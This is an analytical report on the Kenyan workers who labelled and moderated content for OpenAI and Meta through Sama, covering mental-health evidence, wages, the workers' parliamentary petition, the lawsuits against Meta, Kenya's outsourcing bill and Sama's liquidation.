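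Kanyanya examined the moderators about a year after they stopped the work. The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety* reported from his affidavit that he found many still in a "precarious emotional state". At least 40 were misusing alcohol, drugs or medication, according to The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean*. Four had developed a fear of patterns of small holes after seeing images of decomposing bodies. Kanyanya concluded that moderation was the primary cause of the moderators' conditions.

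A psychiatrist's examination is much better evidence than a newspaper interview, but these patients were also claimants, each seeking 50 million shillings for mental distress. Self-selection alone can't explain the result. If 81% of the 144 people examined had severe PTSD, that is about 117 people. Sama made all 260 moderators at the Nairobi office redundant in 2023, so even if everyone Kanyanya did not examine was well, the rate would be around 45%, or somewhat lower if some claimants had left before the redundancies. The more serious doubts are whether the diagnoses are reliable, since one side in a lawsuit commissioned them, and how much of the illness came from losing a job or, for the migrants, the right to stay in Kenya.

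A survey conducted outside any lawsuit found less severe problems. In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) surveyed 160 moderators at an international company, about 80% of its moderators. Around a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress. Those who saw distressing material daily scored four to five points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. The weekly and monthly groups scored about the same as people who rarely saw it. OpenAI used active learning to concentrate harmful text, and these results suggest that spreading the same material more thinly might do less damage. But the survey compared different people at one moment, and those who were already distressed may have found more of the material distressing. Moderators who used the company's wellbeing services had fewer symptoms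 of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering, but their general distress did not differ significantly from that of other moderators.

These findings apply only partly to the OpenAI project. Facebook moderators watched footage of real people, often for years, while the text labellers read for a few months at most, and some of what they read was fiction. On the other hand, Meta says its moderators can blur images or turn them black and white, and *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of protection. Text labellers can't be protected in this way because they have to understand a passage to tag it.

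Studies of people who research child abuse give better evidence about the effects of reading. *Research-Induced Distress Among Qualitative Researchers Who Engage in Research on Child Maltreatment*, a systematic review, covered 30 reports on these researchers, all of which contained evidence that hearing or reading detailed accounts could cause distress. Some of the researchers had trouble sleeping or feared for their own children. The accounts were true, which may make them harder to bear than invented ones, and the review doesn't give a rate of distress that could be applied to the labellers in Nairobi. But it makes their claim that text alone harmed them quite believable.

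Some research teams plan for this risk. Under the protocol for *A multi-state evaluation of extreme risk protection orders*, an American study of court orders that restrict access to guns, assistants could hand back any case file without giving a reason and switch to other tasks when they needed a break. OpenAI believed that Sama's workers had a similar right to refuse. The arrangement costs little, but it only works if workers don't lose a bonus or a contract renewal for refusing.

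### Whether the wage was unfair

Kenya has no universal minimum wage. Perrigo compared the agents' pay with the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi, which was $1.52 an hour, more than any agent took home. The comparison is slightly unfair to Sama, because a minimum wage is normally stated before tax and the agents' pay is stated after tax. Deductions of about 5% for the best-paid agents and 13% for the lowest-paid would account for the difference.

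BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers* (2023), however, reproduced a statement to Quartz in which Sama said it paid between 26,600 and 40,000 shillings a month, more than double the minimum wage and "well above the living wage". An agent's basic salary was below that range, but the explicit-content bonus raised it to about 29,600 shillings. Sama also said that a comparable American wage would be $30 to $45 an hour. That is about 25 times its actual hourly pay, a much larger gap than the difference in prices between Nairobi and the United States.

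The best evidence in Sama's favour is the MIT trial that it cited in its defence. *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya* (Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft, 2021) followed 1,115 young applicants to Sama's ten-day course in digital work. It assigned 281 to a control group, 286 to training alone, and 548 to training with a referral for a job at Sama. About half of the referred group took a job there. After two and a half years, the referred group earned 37% more than the control group (60% more for women and 26% more for men), and its unemployment rate was 10 percentage points lower. Training alone brought no clear gain, so the benefit came from the job.

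Part of the gain came from the referred group working 22% more hours, so its hourly earnings were only about 12% higher. But the control group earned an average of 13,440 shillings a month, and 30% of them were unemployed, while an agent on the OpenAI project made 21,000 shillings a month before any bonus. The referred group was also more satisfied with life, by half a step on a ten-step scale.

Atkin and colleagues put average pay at Sama at $301 a month including benefits, and call it generous, at about 2.5 times the formal minimum wage. That is $1.52 an hour over 22 nine-hour shifts, the same as the minimum wage Perrigo gives for a receptionist. The same pay can look generous or meagre because Kenya sets different minimums for different jobs. Their trial took place before the OpenAI project, and Sama's trainees went on to do mostly tasks such as tagging images.

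If the OpenAI job was better than the alternatives, workers had reason to take it, and they told managers they wanted it when Sama ended the project. But people with few options can gain from a bad offer even when the other side could easily have made a better one. Doubling the agents' take-home pay for all 12,000 hours would have cost roughly $17,000 before tax. OpenAI, which by January 2023 was in talks about a valuation of $29 billion, could have afforded the increase, although it would have needed a way to make sure Sama passed the money on.

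The usual objection to higher pay, that clients will leave if Kenyan labour becomes more expensive, is weaker against this contract than against a general rise in costs across the industry. OpenAI was already paying more than six times what most of the labellers took home, so an extra dollar or two an hour would hardly have decided where it sent the work. For the industry as a whole, the objection is serious. Nerima Wako-Ojiwa, a Kenyan civil rights activist who is very critical of the industry, told CBS News that companies do move to neighbouring countries when workers push for more protection.

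Higher pay would not have addressed the complaint about danger. The explicit-content bonus was worth about 39 cents an hour, or $3.50 a shift. Some people might accept that for a risk they knew about, but the petitioners said their contracts "did not describe sufficiently the nature of the job", according to Condia's *Kenyan content moderators behind ChatGPT ask Parliament to probe Open AI*. Mathenge had been labelling images for self-driving cars when Sama moved him to the OpenAI project. He told Kantrowitz that having any job during the pandemic was "a blessing". A person in that position can't bargain much over conditions, so the case for safeguards is stronger than the case against the wage.

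Fairwork (2023), an independent assessment by a research project at Oxford that scores companies on working conditions, later gave Sama 5 out of 10 and accepted that it paid a living wage. Sama had started with no points and earned them by supplying more evidence and making 24 changes or commitments. Fairwork (2025) lowered the score to 3, after failing to confirm that Sama had carried out seven of the 24. The researchers studied documents, met managers and interviewed 32 current or recent workers. They did not get access to Sama's offices or approval for a company-wide survey, so they recruited these workers through unions, other contacts and social media, and the sample is not representative. A company can also miss a point because it didn't provide enough evidence, even if it met the standard.

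Sama lost the living-wage point because its calculation of living costs left out food for workers' dependants. Its new minimum salary was 30,805 shillings a month, only slightly more than an OpenAI agent had earned with the bonus more than three years earlier. Prices had risen since, so this doesn't prove that the agents earned less than a living wage, but it makes Sama's "well above" claim doubtful. Workers also told Fairwork that compulsory wellness sessions could fall outside their paid hours. Sama responded by changing its overtime policy to count the sessions as working time. It also extended its policy on workplace illness and injury to cover mental health conditions caused by the job.

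## Worker petitions, lawsuits and Sama's liquidation

Sama extended its illness policy to mental health after outside researchers had assessed the company. Richard Mathenge, Mophat Okinyi, Alex Kairu and Bill Mulinya, who had worked on the OpenAI project, wanted Kenyan law to require this kind of protection. In July 2023 they petitioned the National Assembly, the lower house of parliament, on behalf of their whole team.

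*Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation* (Musau, 2023) reports that the moderators said Sama had hired them on temporary contracts without properly explaining the job, and that the work had left them with post-traumatic stress disorder, paranoia, depression and other illnesses. They also said that Sama sent them home when the OpenAI contract ended, although they were severely ill. But most of the group, including Kairu, moved to other Sama projects.

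The petitioners asked parliament to investigate Sama and the other firms in Kenya that do such work for Meta, TikTok, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They also wanted it to examine what the Ministry of Labour had done to protect workers, and they wanted companies that exploit young Kenyans to lose their licences. They proposed laws to regulate the outsourcing of harmful work, protect outsourced workers under the Employment Act, and recognise harmful content as an occupational hazard.

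Recognising the hazard is probably the most useful of these ideas, because workplace safety law would then cover what labellers read as well as physical dangers. Taking away licences would punish an outsourcer in Nairobi but have little effect on a client in San Francisco, which could hire another supplier.

The petition was addressed to Parliament and was not a lawsuit, although Musau calls it "court documents". Parliament can hold an inquiry and change the law, but it doesn't award damages, so even a fully successful petition would not have paid for anyone's treatment. OpenAI responded that it had its own ethical and wellness standards for data labelling, and Sama said it had given its employees full notice. The EastAfrican's *More Kenyans take up dispute-riven tech jobs*, an undated article that mentions the petition, reports that the government was steering more people into the same jobs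 "without any public inquest or known policy review".

In May 2023 more than 150 people who had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT resolved to register a Content Moderators Union, with support from the Communications Workers' Union of Kenya. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes it as Africa's first union of content moderators, though resolving to register is only the first step towards becoming a recognised union. The effort brought the OpenAI labellers into a much larger group, but too late to bargain with Sama over the OpenAI project, which had ended more than a year earlier.

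### Four lawsuits, none of them against OpenAI

Kenyan courts are hearing several cases that involve Sama's work, and reports sometimes mix up the claimants and the sums. The cases below all concern Facebook, and OpenAI is not a defendant in any of them.

| Claimants | Defendants | Main complaint | Money sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Motaung | Sama and Meta | Misleading recruitment, poor conditions, dismissal for organising a union | Compensation for current and former workers |
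| About 185 former moderators | Sama, Meta and Majorel | Sham redundancies and blacklisting | 25.9 billion shillings (about $200 million) |
| 30 former moderators | Sama and Meta | Trauma and exploitation | 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million) |
| Two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute | Meta | Spreading hatred during the war in Tigray | A $1.6 billion fund for victims |

The $1.6 billion relates to the Ethiopian case, which began in December 2022, and not to the moderators (Nothias, 2026, *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*). One of the claimants is Abrham Meareg, whose father was murdered after Facebook posts singled him out as a Tigrayan. Nation.Africa's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook* gives the figure for the main group of moderators, and Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* gives the one for the smaller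 group. Both figures work out at between 120 and 140 million shillings a person.

Motaung, the graduate whom Sama dismissed in 2019, filed his suit on 10 May 2022. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)*, he says that Sama tricked people into taking moderation jobs by advertising them under names such as "call centre agents". He argues that this amounted to forced labour and, for those it brought from abroad, human trafficking. He wants compensation, the same pay scale and health care for outsourced moderators as for Meta's own employees, and an independent human rights audit of the Nairobi office. Sama called the allegations "both inaccurate and disappointing", and says it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues.

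The larger case followed Sama's exit from moderation. In March 2023, 43 or 44 moderators sued Sama, Meta and Majorel, the Luxembourg company that took over the Facebook contract. Others soon joined, bringing the total to between 183 and 187, depending on the source. The moderators say that the redundancies were punishment for organising, and that Majorel, on Meta's instructions, told its recruiters to avoid anyone who had worked at Sama.

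### Whether a Kenyan court can hold a client company responsible

To win damages from Meta, a moderator must show that the Kenyan courts have jurisdiction over the foreign company, that Meta owed a duty to people employed by another firm, and that it breached that duty. After four years of litigation, the courts have settled only the question of jurisdiction.

Meta's lawyers argued that its two companies in the case are based in the United States and Ireland and have no real or virtual presence in Kenya, so neither the labour court nor the Kenyan constitution could bind them. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, replied that Facebook has millions of Kenyan users, earns money from them and pays Kenya's tax on digital services. She cited an Australian ruling that the American company Valve did business in Australia because it had many online customers there, and added that the alleged violations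 took place in Nairobi. The Court of Appeal of Kenya's *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024) records these arguments and the two labour court rulings that Meta was challenging.

Justice Jacob Gakeri gave the first of those rulings, in Motaung's case, on 6 February 2023. Motaung needed the court's permission to deliver legal papers to Meta abroad and had not obtained it. Gakeri could have struck Meta out of the case for that reason, but he decided that doing so would leave important questions unanswered and gave Motaung a chance to correct the mistake. Gakeri granted the permission in January 2024. His reasoning in the 2023 ruling was narrower than JURIST's *Kenya Employment and Labour Court rules allows former Facebook moderator to continue* (2023) suggested, which took the ruling to mean that Meta could be sued in Kenya. The passages that the appeal judges quoted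 are about procedure, though Nothias writes that Meta's business in Kenya helped to persuade the judge.

On 20 April 2023, Justice Mathews Nduma Nderi held that the moderators' case was a dispute between employers and employees, the kind the labour court exists to decide. He also held that it made no difference whether the alleged violations happened in a physical or a virtual space within the court's jurisdiction. He left the disputed facts for trial.

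On 20 September 2024, Meta lost its appeals against the February ruling on working conditions and the April ruling on the dismissals, MyJoyOnline reported. The High Court reached a similar result in the Ethiopian case in April 2025. According to *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026), the court relied on Facebook having a content review centre in Nairobi when the claimants filed their petition. Sama ran that centre, so Meta's use of a contractor helped bring it under the jurisdiction of the Kenyan courts.

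The second hurdle is harder. Meta says that it never employed the moderators, and a written contract supports its position, since Sama hired Motaung and accepts that it was his employer. His lawyers answer that Sama was Meta's agent, because Sama's staff worked in Facebook's internal systems and Meta's software tracked their screen time and movement. According to the summary by the Employment and Labour Relations Court of Kenya (2023), he also argued that his work was directly related to Facebook's survival and improvement.

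In June 2023 Justice Byram Ongaya held that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", partly because they used its software. He ordered Sama to stop the redundancies and keep paying people, and Meta to provide medical and psychological care. The Court of Appeal later set aside orders he had made on working conditions, apparently these. The Citizen's *Court of Appeal rules Facebook owner can be sued in Kenyan courts* reports that it did so because he had issued final orders at a preliminary stage. The appeal judges objected to the timing, so the question of who employed the moderators remains open, and Ongaya's view may still prevail at trial.

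Some of these arguments would apply to OpenAI better than others. Labelling was as closely tied to improving OpenAI's product as moderation was to Facebook, and OpenAI chose the text and took questions from the labellers. But OpenAI says it set no productivity targets, and its contract had ended by the spring of 2022, so nobody suing now could rely on a current operation in Nairobi as the Ethiopian claimants did. A victory for the moderators would help former labellers who wanted to sue OpenAI, but their case would still not be easy.

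### Failed talks and the position in 2026

Meta agreed in August 2023 to mediation led by Kenya's former chief justice, Willy Mutunga. The sides had 21 days to settle and extended the deadline, but the talks collapsed in October. Foxglove, which supports the moderators, told eNCA that Meta and Sama had made "very little attempt" to address the main issues, and Mutemi accused them of buying time. Both statements come from the moderators' side, and the talks were confidential. The moderators then asked the court to punish Meta for not paying their wages as an earlier order required. TimesLIVE's *Kenyan judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023) reported that Nderi refused because Meta had not breached the order "deliberately and contemptuously".

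The appeal ruling should have allowed the case to go to trial, but Nderi postponed further rulings due on 12 February 2026. The claimants called the delay a setback and were considering asking the chief justice to intervene, according to AllAfrica's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners* (2026). One claimant, Naftali Wambalo, said the wait was worsening the psychological harm.

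In April, the labour court, which had joined Motaung's case to the moderators', ordered a Meta director, Laura O'Hanlon, to appear for cross-examination, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). She had said in a sworn statement that Meta took no part in hiring or dismissing moderators and that its moderation system had no surveillance features. The moderators dispute both points, which are central to their argument that Meta was in effect their employer. The court also summoned people who had made statements for Sama and for the occupational safety authorities, and rejected Sama's request to dismiss an amended version of Motaung's petition. On 22 April the parties were still waiting for a hearing date.

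The suit by 30 moderators adds another claim against the same two companies. Muthoni reports that a worker identified only as MAE accuses them of abuse and intimidation, and of dismissing anyone who did not comply.

### The bill on outsourcing firms

While the moderators were winning in court, Kenya's politicians were considering the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill 2024, which deals with business process outsourcing, the industry in which firms such as Sama do work for clients abroad. Accounts of the bill seem to conflict. TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* presents it as a way to make these firms liable for their workers' claims. A group of 35 tech workers, who have challenged the bill in the High Court, say it is meant to shield Meta and Sama from lawsuits.

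TechCabal's description of the provisions helps to explain the disagreement. The bill would make employers responsible for providing the tools workers need, whoever owns them, and stop employers from escaping liability by saying that somebody else benefited from the work. Both rules make it harder for an outsourcer to blame its client. But they could also protect the client, because the moderators' case against Meta rests partly on their use of its software and its benefit from their work. If the law treats those facts as normal features of a job with Sama, they become much weaker evidence against Meta. On this reading, the bill would make Sama easier to sue and Meta harder to sue, so the workers have good reason to worry that it protects Meta but less reason to say that it protects Sama.

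The government's main argument for changing the law is jobs. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the workers say that the president announced on 9 December 2024 that he would change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits, and that the majority leader confirmed that technology companies had threatened to pull their investments unless the bill passed. The threat is believable because clients can move this work to other countries. That is also a reason for caution, since a law written to please a particular client brings the country no lasting benefit if that client leaves anyway.

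The workers argue that the Senate passed the bill unconstitutionally because it held no public hearings. They asked for an urgent order to stop the National Assembly from considering it. The High Court scheduled a hearing for 14 October 2025. At that stage the bill was not yet law.

### The end of the Meta contract and Sama's liquidation

Sama continued to label data for Meta after it left content moderation in 2023. Vota (2026) traces this work back to 2017 in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*. Meta later ended the data labelling contract, and on 16 April 2026 Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reported that Sama had tried and failed to keep the work. Sama's country head, Annepeace Alwala, told staff in a statement carried by Outsource Accelerator that "client programs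 evolve" and that the company was supporting those affected.

Vota, who once promoted this kind of outsourcing as a route out of poverty, criticises the development organisations that backed it. They had good evidence, including the MIT trial, that a job at Sama raised a person's income. But workers left Sama one at a time during that trial, and nobody had studied what happens when more than a thousand people with the same skills start looking for work in the same city in the same month.

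The Oversight Lab, a digital rights group that also supports the challenge to the outsourcing bill, called on the government to intervene urgently and on Kenya to rethink its reliance on the industry. According to Hapa Kenya (2026), the group said that most of those losing their jobs were AI training workers and that Meta and Sama's decisions had affected nearly 2,000 Kenyans so far. Hapa Kenya suggests in a second article that the lawsuits were the deeper reason for Meta's departure. That is possible, but the timing is weak evidence, because the companies had been in court for almost four years and a departure at any point in that period would have coincided with the litigation.

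On 9 November 2026 TIME reported that Sama was winding down and selling its assets. Perrigo had seen a letter to creditors in which the company cited lawsuits as a reason. Damages on the moderators' main claims probably did not ruin Sama, since those claims were still waiting for a hearing in April, though legal fees and bad publicity can also weaken a business. The loss of one of its largest contracts seven months earlier is at least as good an explanation as the lawsuits.

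Liquidation makes it very unlikely that the people suing Sama will be paid in full. A liquidator sells what a company owns and divides the money among those it owes. Lenders with a claim on particular assets are usually paid first, and many countries also give some priority to unpaid wages. People whose claims for damages are still undecided generally share whatever remains. Even without liquidation, Sama could hardly have paid the 25.9 billion shillings that the main group of moderators want, which is nearly three times the $70 million it had raised from investors.

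The moderators' prospects also depend on which company is closing. They are suing Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited, but Samasource Impact Sourcing Inc. issued the redundancy notice in April. If the Kenyan company survives, the case against it can continue, but a judgment would be worth little if the subsidiary has no work and no parent company to fund it.

Meta can afford to pay, so the unresolved question of whether it owed the moderators anything is now the most important one in the case. The outsourcing bill also matters more, because a law that lets workers claim only against their direct employer is of little use to them when that employer is in liquidation.

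Eight days after TIME's report, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) covered a statement in which the Oversight Lab made a similar complaint, that workers end up pursuing a contractor while the company that benefited from their work stays uninvolved. The Oversight Lab wants compensation for data workers, investigations into the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing. Meta argues in court that it "was not and has never been" Motaung's employer.
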